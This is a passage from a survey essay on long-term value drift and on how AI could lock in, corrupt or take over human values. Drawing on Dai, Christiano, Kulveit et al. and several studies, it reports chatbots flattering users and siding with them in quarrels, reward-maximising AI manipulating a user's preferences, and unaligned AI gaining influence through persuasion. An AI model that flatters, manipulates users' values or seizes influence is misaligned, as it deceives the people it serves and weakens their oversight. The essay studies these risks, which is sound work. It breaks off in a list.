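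*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. Hanson fears the loss of liberal values and several centuries of innovation, but these are losses by the standards of the culture that would disappear. Hanson agreed in the comments that this was his point. He said people value things about their culture that very different successors would not preserve, so they have reason to prevent its replacement, just as Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to prevent its fall.

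Hanson tells people who don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to survive. One reader answered that he would rather have freedom and tolerance last for a while than have bad values last longer.

Hanson is right that values must survive to do any good, but their survival is no evidence that they are good. Stronger selection would therefore be a poor remedy for moral error, even if it were achievable. Hanson himself finds the ways of strengthening selection unattractive. Splitting the world into insular groups would slow innovation, and reviving poverty, war and disease would do obvious harm.

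### Values that have to last

Ngo worried about much longer periods. He thought that no known mind or form of government was likely to work well indefinitely. He was unsure which changes in values we should welcome, so he didn't ask for values to stay the same. But he thought some results would clearly be unacceptable, such as caring about very few beings or wanting one's enemies to suffer as much as possible, and he wasn't confident that humanity would avoid them by default.

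The oldest modern democracies have lasted only a few centuries, and some democracies have elected the leaders who ended them. Replacing a single ruler with a larger group may not change the problem much. Ngo mentions Alex Zhu's suggestion that keeping a person's values coherent is roughly the same problem as keeping a civilisation's coherent, since both are made of parts that often have different goals. All this shows that we lack evidence of safety, since nobody has watched any mind or government for a million years, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely.

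Restarting a stored copy of a trusted mind every 30 days would stop that mind from drifting, but each new copy would know nothing about what had happened since the recording. It would have to rely on its predecessors' notes or on advisers, and either could accumulate errors. After a million years, a month might not be long enough to learn what kinds of beings existed, let alone how to treat them. Each copy would then have to apply its values under an extreme distributional shift. Someone would also have to choose the mind and guard the recording, and every copy would have any moral fault that the original had.

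### Wrongs that a society does not see

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that almost every society has been guilty of some great wrong without knowing it, and that ours probably is too. He calls a serious wrong a moral catastrophe if it affects a very large number of people and involves many members of society. Such a catastrophe doesn't require values to drift, since they may have been wrong all along.

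Williams's first reason is historical. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks many crusaders, conquistadors and slave-owners sincerely believed they were doing right. His parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are correct, his generation would be the first to find them obvious. He thinks it naive to assume we live at that exact moment.

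His second reason is that there are so many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% sure, for each of 15 independent practices, that it isn't catastrophic. The chance that none of them is catastrophic is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is. One candidate is the slaughter of about 100 million pigs a year in the United States. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year. A country can also err in opposite directions, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently.

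The 46% assumes that the 15 mistakes are independent. If they were mutually exclusive, the chance that we are making one of them would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. But the same habits of judgement produce all our moral opinions. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that those habits lead us to get all 15 wrong, and otherwise we get all 15 right. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then only 5%. This makes the historical argument stronger, since it shows that many societies did have large blind spots.

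Williams assumes that there are objective moral truths, and accepts that someone who denies this can reject his argument. A weaker version would still work without that assumption. Many slave-owners might have rejected slavery by their own standards if they had known more and thought harder, and the same may be true of something we do now.

Williams recommends faster intellectual progress, so that society finds its mistakes, and more flexibility, so that it can correct them. Avoiding every suspect practice won't work when the possible mistakes lie in opposite directions. A flexible society would save money for moral emergencies and write laws that expire unless people renew them. He thinks this goal could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, including a more austere life and less privacy, and admits that such measures might themselves need reversing. But flexibility helps with bad changes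 as much as good ones, so a constitution that makes it easy to abolish slavery may also make it easy to restore.

### A model of drift and correction

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a single number represents a society's values, the best values are at 0, and the society starts there. At each step, the number goes up or down by 1 at random. The moves partly cancel out, so the typical distance from 0 grows with the square root of the number of steps. It is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000.

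Now suppose the society also corrects 1% of its accumulated error at each step. The correction is tiny near 0 but grows with the error until it balances the new random moves. If V is the square of the typical distance, they balance when V = 0.99² × V + 1. This gives V = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9801), or about 50, and a typical distance of about 7 units.

| Error corrected at each step | Typical distance after 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
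|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 22 | 22 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Even weak correction greatly reduces drift over a long period, though it makes little difference over a short one. This also holds for a steady push in one direction, such as the return to foragers' tastes that Hanson suspects. A push of a tenth of a unit per step would carry values 1,000 units away after 10,000 steps, but only about 10 units away with 1% correction.

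So the dispute is mainly about whether a society has a reliable means of correction. Hanson thinks selection used to provide one and has largely stopped. A reader of his blog answered that people now have science, and no longer have to wait for a famine to replace one farming culture with another. They have noticed falling birth rates and might deliberately do something about them. Hanson accepts that a culture might reason its way to adaptive values, but this would correct only the mistakes that threaten survival.

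Correction also has to pull values towards the best ones. Selection pulls them towards whichever values spread, and monthly restarts pull them towards those of the original mind. If the original mind's values are 50 units from the best ones, the restarts will keep society's values about 50 units away too.

According to the blog post *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), the philosopher Michael Huemer sees the decline of slavery, torture and genocidal war as a sign that societies are adopting objectively better values. But values that wandered at random would also look like progress to the people living at the end, because older values would tend to differ more from their own. Objections that people made at the time are better evidence of real progress. Enslaved people hated slavery long before their owners' descendants condemned it, and abolitionists succeeded partly by making others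 listen to enslaved people. This kind of correction seems real, but it works poorly for animals and future people, who can't complain.

Even a good means of correction may not be enough over very long periods. With 1% correction, values would be more than 30 units off in only about one step in 40,000, but over a million steps they would very probably get that far off at least once. If a society destroyed its means of correction when that happened, its values would then drift uncorrected.

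### How AI could stop drift and preserve mistakes

Earlier attempts to make a policy permanent depended on later generations accepting them. Williams describes the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent the Civil War. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any further amendment on the subject. Too few states ratified it. Even if it had become law, later Americans could have reinterpreted it, ignored it or overthrown the government that enforced it.

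Advanced AI could close off these routes. Software doesn't age, and engineers can store many identical copies and use them to repair any that change. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future. They also argue that institutions built on such AI could, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

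Locking in a civilisation's values would address Ngo's worry about drift but make Williams's worry much worse. If a Roman government had locked in its values, it would have preserved the ban on human sacrifice along with slavery and crucifixion. People who locked in today's values might also preserve mistakes along with good values, and they would be unable to tell which were the mistakes.

Lock-in could be feasible without being likely. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it was supported only by some informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, and not by an in-depth technical report. An institution that lasted for millions of years would also have to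 defeat or outlast every rival. Even storing values perfectly wouldn't settle how to apply them to new things. The guardians of an unaltered rule against killing people might still have to decide whether deleting a copied mind counts as killing.

A society could try to make permanent only its ways of correcting mistakes, such as free speech and regular elections, and leave everything else open to change. That seems much safer than making a full set of values permanent, though people would still have to agree on which rules to protect and could be wrong about those too.

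### When institutions no longer need people

AI could also weaken correction without anyone trying to make anything permanent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and thought to function. Nobody has yet seen how they behave without that need. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

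Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave even dictators some reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either. Oil states are a partial precedent, since several fund themselves from oil, need little from their citizens and give them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive the change.

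Kulveit and colleagues describe a cultural safeguard much like Hanson's. A custom or ideology that severely harms its followers tends to disappear when their community fails, which limits the damage it can do. Hanson thinks this safeguard has already become very weak. Kulveit and colleagues think it still rules out the worst cases, because an ideology needs living people to spread it, but that AI could remove this limit too. Their early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, and the posts became training data for later models, including other companies' models, which could then easily imitate it. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because of this ease of imitation.

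AI could also speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to learn which new ideas and entertainments are dangerous. In the simple model, the steps would become larger and more frequent while correction became weaker. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough to prevent this, because competition would still push companies and governments to replace people with AI.

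Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, though new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. People also act on what they expect, as when customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Jedlička thinks that expecting very powerful AI could lead people into major social conflict before it arrives, and that this conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the process.

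Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise. They argue that companies which profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth, but resistance can fail, and strikes or refusals to serve are less effective against an employer or an army that can do without people. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

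## The case that even well-behaved AI would damage human values by default

Kulveit and colleagues expect obedient AI to weaken institutions. Wei Dai worries about individual minds, and his concern would apply even to one person with one sincerely helpful AI.

He described several ways such an AI could accidentally damage people's values. It could give them power and novelty faster than their moral development could keep up. It could also invent options that some human drives can't resist, such as stronger versions of addictive video games and social media. While trying to work out what people most want, it could end up searching for whatever makes their values go wrong. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because the user had sincerely asked for help with a moral question.

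In all of these cases the AI is doing its job, so making it more obedient would not help.

### Technology that outruns understanding

New addictions and dangerous technologies would keep arriving without AI, but Dai thinks AI would, by default, speed up their arrival more than it speeds up progress in understanding how to handle them, which would be a harmful form of differential progress.

How much AI speeds up invention matters less than whether learning keeps pace, as an example with hypothetical numbers shows. Suppose a society meets one new temptation every ten years and takes eight years to learn to live with each, so it copes. If AI makes invention ten times faster but learning only twice as fast, a new temptation arrives every year and each takes four years to master. After 20 years the society has met 20 temptations and learned to handle five. If AI had made both ten times faster,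 the society would still be coping.

Dai's own example is a world that has not yet invented nuclear weapons. Someone builds an aligned AI that is extremely good at designing them and only a little better than people at everything else. Everybody would prefer that nobody developed such weapons. But if more than one country can use the AI, the weapons arrive early relative to every other kind of progress, presumably because each country fears another will get them first. The world is worse off even though each AI serves its own government faithfully. Dai gave this example to a commenter who thought an aligned AI could not cause such a problem.

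Dai suspected that understanding would lag behind because several approaches to alignment would mostly speed up work on problems whose answers are relatively easy to check. He used the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking from computer science that sorts problems roughly by how many rounds of challenge and reply it takes to verify an answer. Moral philosophy might be high in this ranking or outside it. Engineers can test a new weapon, but nobody knows how to test a theory of what we owe to simulated creatures. Shah pointed out that people have worked on the question of what is good for thousands of years without reaching much consensus.

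Dai noted that aligned AI might push progress in a bad direction compared with a world without AI, yet still be much better than a world with only unaligned AI. So his argument is not a reason to stop trying to align AI.

The prediction that understanding will lag is plausible but hard to test. Today's chatbots discuss ethics as readily as they write software, which one might not expect from Dai's nuclear example. But they can discuss ethics fluently without making progress in it, and if moral answers are hard to check, we would also struggle to tell whether AI was improving them.

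### Whether power corrupts

The best-known evidence that power corrupts, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is weak. Students playing guards bullied students playing prisoners, but archive recordings later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough. When the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study with the BBC thirty years after the Stanford experiment, the guards were reluctant to impose their authority.

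A subtler laboratory finding is also in doubt. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked 57 students to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a capital E on their foreheads. A third of those who recalled having power drew the E so that it was the right way round for themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated ten psychology experiments with more than 3,000 people, did not reproduce the effect.

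Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) found more support in experiments with real money. Leaders decided the payments to themselves and their followers, and some options paid the leader more but left the group with less in total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders chose those options more often when they had more followers or more freedom of choice. In another, with 240 people, the more honest participants behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

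The experimenters decided how much power each leader had, so the result can't be explained by selfish people seeking power. But it doesn't establish that anyone's values changed, because power may only have let people act on values they already had. Power in a laboratory session is also far from the kind Dai has in mind, such as control of space colonies or vast virtual worlds. On balance, the evidence supports some concern about power, but it gives almost no indication of how quickly moral development could catch up with a sudden increase in power.

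### Giving people what they like

An AI that looks for what people like most picks the options they respond to most strongly. The more options it tries, the more likely it is that the one it picks exploits a quirk in people's judgement, as with the helper that searched a million unfamiliar outcomes and picked one its user had scored at random. A company can make an addictive product this way without intending to, by keeping whatever people come back to.

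A further problem arises if the AI can change what people like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. Standard models of AI training score each outcome with a fixed formula, but in the paper's model the score also depends on the person's state of mind at the time, which the AI's actions can alter.

Their simplest example is a man called Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob hates the idea and would score being shown them at −100, but seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, it will show him the theories, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Over ten steps the total is −100 + 9 × 100, or 800. The original Bob would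 have scored the same ten steps at −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time work much like this, because each click records what the person wants at that moment, after any influence the system has already had. An alternative is to learn someone's preferences at the start and keep using them. That would protect Bob but harm Charlie, who in another of their examples uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would encourage those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them. And if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one.

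This shows what some kinds of training would reward, not that commercial chatbots behave this way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by examining conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. It also studies a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Sharma and colleagues used AI to help write 360 prompts in which users invited the chatbot to take over their judgement, for example by asking it to make a moral decision for them. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and checked whether the preference model tended to favour those that accepted the invitation. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that accepted, so the model gave the chatbot little incentive either to take over people's judgement or to refrain. The test covered single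 replies, whereas Bob's AI gains by accepting a loss now for higher scores later. Carroll and colleagues show that, under fairly weak conditions, maximising people's current preferences over a long enough period always creates an incentive to influence those preferences.

### Why the AI can't simply ask

A possible objection is that a well-behaved AI should check with its user before doing anything that might affect the user's values. One of Dai's commenters went further, arguing that an AI much cleverer than Dai would foresee the danger too and, if it shared his dislike of corrupting people, would try hard to avoid doing so.

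Dai answered that many users won't have thought of the problem or won't care about it, and under some approaches to alignment their AIs would care no more than they do. Even an AI that cared a great deal would face many choices it couldn't settle by itself, and might not know how to ask about them without corrupting the person it asks. In the example of the computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved, the AI has to describe the creatures to ask whether the player minds switching the game off. Calling them "creatures that may be suffering" or "patterns in the game's memory" would push the player toward opposite answers. A full and fair description might require teaching the player a course in philosophy, which would also change the player's views.

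*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites earlier research in which even neutrally asking people to reflect on their values changed the priorities they reported.

Dai thinks an AI that avoids everything that might corrupt its user may be paralysed, or forced to make many poor choices because they seem safe. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem in their model, where they compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change. Each definition either allowed influence people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. Under the cautious definitions, inaction was the only acceptable choice in many situations.

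Engineers have faced a milder version of this problem. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes automated systems, such as self-driving cars, that have to stay safe whatever the people around them do. When engineers lack a good model of human behaviour, they assume the worst, and the machine is often far too cautious even in ordinary conditions. A better model of people allows a less cautious machine, but nobody yet has such a model for human values.

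Dai's commenter thought the AI could weigh delay like any other downside, since most people would consider it bad to be outcompeted while their AI did nothing. That seems right but incomplete. Carroll and colleagues also note that people manage to help one another in ways they find acceptable without a general theory of changing preferences. A good teacher changes what pupils care about and seldom harms them. But pupils also have other teachers, parents and friends, and no teacher has tested a million ways of presenting a lesson to see which one pupils respond to most.

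### Whether people would notice

Persuasive but mistaken arguments are hard to study because anyone who has fallen for one believes it is sound. Shah's objection, that explicit reasoning lets people notice when their intuitions have failed, is most relevant to these arguments.

Dai thought people might eventually reach correct judgements through explicit reasoning, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But perhaps only the small fraction who are especially good at it would succeed, and reasoning could often be wrong in the meantime. Intuition and reasoning can also err together, or people can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. People who notice a conflict between them still have to decide what to do about it. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human persuaders had already got past this safeguard. Shah agreed, on balance, that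 extremely persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist.

He also mentioned that a picture altered to fool one image classifier tends to fool others with different designs, so combining several classifiers mostly doesn't help. This finding makes the safeguard look weaker. Intuition and reasoning probably differ more than two classifiers do, but they share the same person's wishes.

Another commenter disagreed with both of them because he thought reflection was dangerous and instinct was a safety check on it. He would rather trust the gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong than a grand theory that says killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age. Twentieth-century history gives his view a good deal of support. Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience, and asked what the commenter's gut feeling was about the creatures in the computer game.

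Researchers can test on a small scale whether ordinary people notice when a friendly AI is distorting their judgement.

### Flattering chatbots

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. This is hardly ideal behaviour, but users like it and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

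Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight turns with a chatbot that was set to be either flattering or not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read about imaginary conflicts.

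The participants showed no sign of noticing a problem. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers part of the same research, participants also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no detectable difference. The flattery worked better on people who thought the adviser was objective.

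The preprint also suggests why explicit reasoning gave so little protection. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Someone can reason well and still reach a bad conclusion if relevant considerations are missing.

The experiments compared flattering and unflattering replies, so some of the gap may come from the unflattering replies making people doubt themselves. The participants also reported what they intended to do, not what they did. Most of the effect looks like a mistaken belief rather than a change of values, as when Yudkowsky's Fred asked for the wrong box. A woman who thinks people should apologise when they are in the wrong may keep that principle after talking to a flattering chatbot, and conclude that this time she was in the right. But if chatbots tell her for years that she is right in every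 quarrel, the principle will have very little effect on how she lives.

### What people hand over in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, other Claude models read the conversations and rated how far each might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For value judgements, a severe rating meant that the user systematically handed moral decisions to the chatbot. On a sample that people also rated, the models' ratings were within one level of the human ones more than 95% of the time.

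An AI that could distort someone's judgement may not do so, just as doctors could mislead the patients who rely heavily on them but mostly don't. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
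| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes cases where the potential was only moderate, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the one for severe potential. The rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean about 48,000 daily conversations in which someone hands over their moral judgement to a severe degree.

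In the typical case of possible value distortion, someone described a partner, relative or colleague and asked "am I wrong?" or what to do. The chatbot called the other person toxic or manipulative, and the user accepted this. Users rarely pushed back. Anthropic stresses in its summary of the research that people gave up their judgement voluntarily and the chatbot went along with them, rather than steering them in a direction of its own. This is close to Dai's prediction of an AI that damages people's values at their own request.

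The method detected no actual distortion of values in that week. This is the most important result for his argument, but it is hard to interpret, because the method could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would miss anyone whose values had changed without their noticing. It did find regret that users expressed, such as complaints of "it wasn't me" about messages the chatbot had written for them.

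Users' ratings fit the idea that people don't notice the distortion at the time. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. The share of thumbs up fell below average where there were signs that users had acted against or misjudged their own values, but it stayed high where users had adopted false beliefs. Regret gives users some protection, but people who have come to believe in a conspiracy against them don't feel it.

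Moderate and severe cases became more common in this rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect changes in the models, in who gives ratings, or in how willing people are to discuss their troubles with a chatbot. The researchers could not separate these explanations. Anthropic says newer models flatter less, but it doesn't expect less flattery to solve the problem by itself, because users contribute to it so actively.

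### A chatbot told not to take sides

Flattery is a known fault, and companies are trying to reduce it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested a better-behaved chatbot, which was instructed to help people think and leave the decision to them. In their preregistered study, 200 American adults each worked through three real dilemmas that people had posted online. One was whether to take a better job in another city when a partner preferred to stay. Another involved an 18-year-old whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and the third involved a young man planning to move out while his family struggled for money and relied on him to care for a younger sibling.

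For each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. They did the first and last dilemmas without AI. For the middle one, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The chatbots' instructions named no values and prohibited advocating any, recommending an action or settling the question. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written restatement of the considerations already in the dilemma.

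The questionnaire measures how much a person cares about some values compared with others. Rahman and colleagues compared two broad sets of values. Personal focus covers openness to change and self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. Social focus covers tradition, security and concern for others. All four groups of participants began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups had moved to the personal side.

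| Chatbot | Shift towards personal focus, compared with the control group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

The points are on a six-point scale. The effect size d is the shift divided by the spread of people's scores before any of them used AI. If those scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.51 would move someone from the middle of the original group to about the 70th percentile, and a d of 0.37 to about the 64th. Rahman and colleagues say this is comparable to the effect of experiments designed to change people's values.

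By the next dilemma, the shift had largely disappeared. The remaining differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, but their advice did not become more similar to each other's. Their opinion of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities had moved, so people who liked it less were not noticeably less influenced.

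Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots brought out the values prevalent in the rich Western societies that shaped them, which would explain why three companies' products pushed in the same direction. Extra thinking time is a simpler possible explanation. The chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the middle dilemma than the control group, and anyone who thinks longer about a young man under pressure from his family may sympathise more with his wish to live his own life. The experiment can't separate this effect from the chatbot's.

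It is also unclear whether the shift was harmful. Almost all of it came from participants giving more weight to self-enhancement, while their raw scores for concern for others hardly changed. Some people probably give their own interests too little weight. The shift would count as value corruption only if participants rejected it on learning how it came about, and the researchers did not report asking them.

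The experiment shows that an AI can move people's priorities in a consistent direction without being told to, while appearing neutral to everyone involved. The shift fades within the hour, so it does little to support Dai's fear of lasting corruption, and nobody has tested whether it builds up with repeated use. But people usually consult a chatbot about a dilemma just before they decide what to do, so someone may accept a job or end a relationship while the shift lasts and have to live with that decision after it fades.

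## The case that the problem can wait, or that AI will help to solve it

Paul Christiano accepts that AI may damage people's values but thinks other work should come first, and Rohin Shah holds a similar view. They expect later AI, or better-trained people, to deal with much of the problem. Others would rather make the outcome depend less on people being safe. Dai has proposed an AI that would not ultimately rely on the people around it, and the blogger Matthew Adelstein wants AI to take over the most important decisions altogether. Dai has also argued that people may need to stop developing AI for decades to have time to solve such problems.

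### Leaving most of the work to later AI

Christiano thinks deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he puts alignment first, because AI that isn't trying to help people won't help them with their own flaws. If alignment succeeds, he expects AI systems will eventually do far more work on what corrupts values and how to prevent it than people can do now.

Part of Christiano's reason was that he thought he could contribute most to alignment, since he had developed one of the main approaches to it and much of what he had learned was hard to pass on. He supported other people's work on human safety. This claim about his own work is weaker than the claim that the problem can wait, since a field may need both kinds of work even if he should do only one.

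Shah described a more general reason for waiting. Researchers who make AI safer step by step, as it becomes more capable, can leave human safety problems for later. Dai thought this made sense but wanted researchers at least to acknowledge that somebody would have to solve those problems, and Shah agreed.

Waiting is reasonable only if people can still make good use of the help when it arrives. Christiano himself warned that a lot of damage could happen before AI was capable enough to make today's thinking obsolete. In particular, people might build AI that was good at manipulation and comparatively bad at helping anyone work out what they wanted. He listed four kinds of useful work for the meantime:

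- learning more about how to deliberate well, which pressures corrupt people's values, and how to avoid them
- building AI that is better at helping people to clarify what they really want
- changing institutions, policies and surroundings, for instance through the default settings of technologies that could manipulate people
- giving very wise people more influence, whether they gain it by acquiring resources or by earning others' trust

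He thought default settings could make a huge difference for people who have no strong views about how their preferences should change. This looks more urgent now than it did in 2018, since developers choose how much a chatbot flatters its users by default. The last measure is riskier, because power may corrupt wise people too, and the public could be wrong about who is wise.

Richard Ngo, who included human safety problems in his 2019 list of arguments for AI safety, also thought we might be able to postpone them until civilisation was stable. AI might then help by reducing value drift. He later added a note that he no longer really thought of this as an AI safety problem, without explaining why. The note doesn't imply that the problem has become less serious.

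### Training the supervisors

Shah also hoped for a remedy that people could apply sooner, which was to train the people who supervise AI not to have human safety problems. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that this would make the technical work a lot easier. He imagined that each AI would have its own highly trained supervisors and learn patterns of reasoning from them. If the supervisors were careful about new technology, the AI would learn to consider whether people were ready for an invention before supplying it, and the supervisors wouldn't have to rule on every request.

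Dai pointed out that somebody would also have to stop everyone else from running an AI without the same training, which would make the supervisors a kind of cabal. Such power might corrupt them, and he thought it would be hard to devise training that reliably prevented this. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled the idea out.

Christiano also identified a limit to this idea. In his approach to alignment, some people train AI to reason helpfully, and others use the finished AI to get what they want. Teaching can make the trainers more careful, although Christiano thought that most of their safety problems would remain and that the method would have to tolerate them. But experts cannot stand in for the users, because the AI's job is to find out what the users want. Shah confirmed that he had meant only the trainers. A well-trained AI could therefore still serve someone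 who was corrupt or easily misled.

Shah doubted that deliberate value manipulation needed separate treatment. He saw it as one case of a wider danger, that rival AIs could do terrible things even if each was aligned with its owner, much as nuclear-armed states could today. He preferred to avoid having such rivals, though he admitted that this seemed very hard.

Dai replied that AIs might remove the wider danger by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way each side could verify. But the terms of a merger would reflect how much power each side had beforehand. Dai expected people with complicated values and moral doubts to be in a weak position by then, because they are harder to protect from manipulation than people who are sure of a simple goal. A peace agreement would preserve whatever the manipulators had gained.

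### Matching what unaligned AI does

People who put off working out their values will need enough power to act on them later. Christiano's condition for this, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people can "steal" it by doing something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, as money is, so that people with aligned AI could collect it now and decide later what to use it for.

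Christiano thinks persuasion is one place where the assumption may fail. People can change their minds, so an unaligned AI can gain influence by changing what they want. If the AI's own goal is fixed, people can't change it in return, however good their AI is at copying.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose unaligned AI starts with 10% of the world's resources and people with aligned AI start with 90%. If people's AIs invest, build and defend themselves as well as the unaligned AI does, the shares needn't change. But if persuasion moves 1% of people's remaining resources to the unaligned AI each year, and none comes back, people's share falls to about 33% after a century.

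In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai argued that other human mistakes would cause similar trouble. For example, a user might be unable to copy a complicated strategy because they don't understand it. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that works out the user's true goals and pursues them as well as it can, especially if unaligned AIs are exploiting the mistakes. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, which means roughly that it lets people correct it and stay in control. Dai saw a basic tension between corrigibility and winning a long competition.

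Christiano answered that he was thinking of users who tell their AI to make them money and keep them in control of any company it starts and its profits, not users who tell it to start a car company because they have heard those are profitable. The AI would use everything it knew to do this. He also said that a user's preferences meant the ones the user would have on reflection.

Another commenter, Issa Rice, found this confusing and listed six ways in which a preference could be short-term or long-term. Rice asked why the present user would be happy with an AI that followed the preferences of a more reflective self, given that the point of reflection is to change people's minds. Christiano said that he cared about a person's "actual preferences", and accepted that nobody has a definition of these to check an answer against. A process of reflection could get them wrong, for instance by producing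 a selfish person whose values were opposed to those of the present one.

His reply deals with an AI that takes its user too literally, but it makes success depend on how well the AI predicts the results of a reflection that may never take place. Christiano added that the assumption might also fail because people give their resources to an unaligned AI when it seems like a good idea at the time.

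The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later argued that people with good values may be at a competitive disadvantage, even if the technical problem of alignment has been solved. People who care about beauty or preventing suffering might lose to "locust-like" rivals who seek growth and power for their own sake. Suppose two groups start out equal, but one reinvests everything and grows at 3% a year, while the other spends a little on what it values and grows at 2%. After 1,000 years the first group will be about 17,000 times as large as the second. The second group could copy the first by saving now and spending later, but it would have to postpone what it cared about for as long as the competition lasted.

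### An AI that answers to idealised people

Dai's hybrid proposal is meant to work even if the people around the AI become corrupt. It has five steps:

1. The designers describe a group of idealised humans. Dai's example is a set of detailed computer copies of human brains, living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world. Nothing forces them into strange situations, and no powerful outsider can manipulate them.
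2. The designers give the AI a final goal that refers to the values this group would settle on after reflection.
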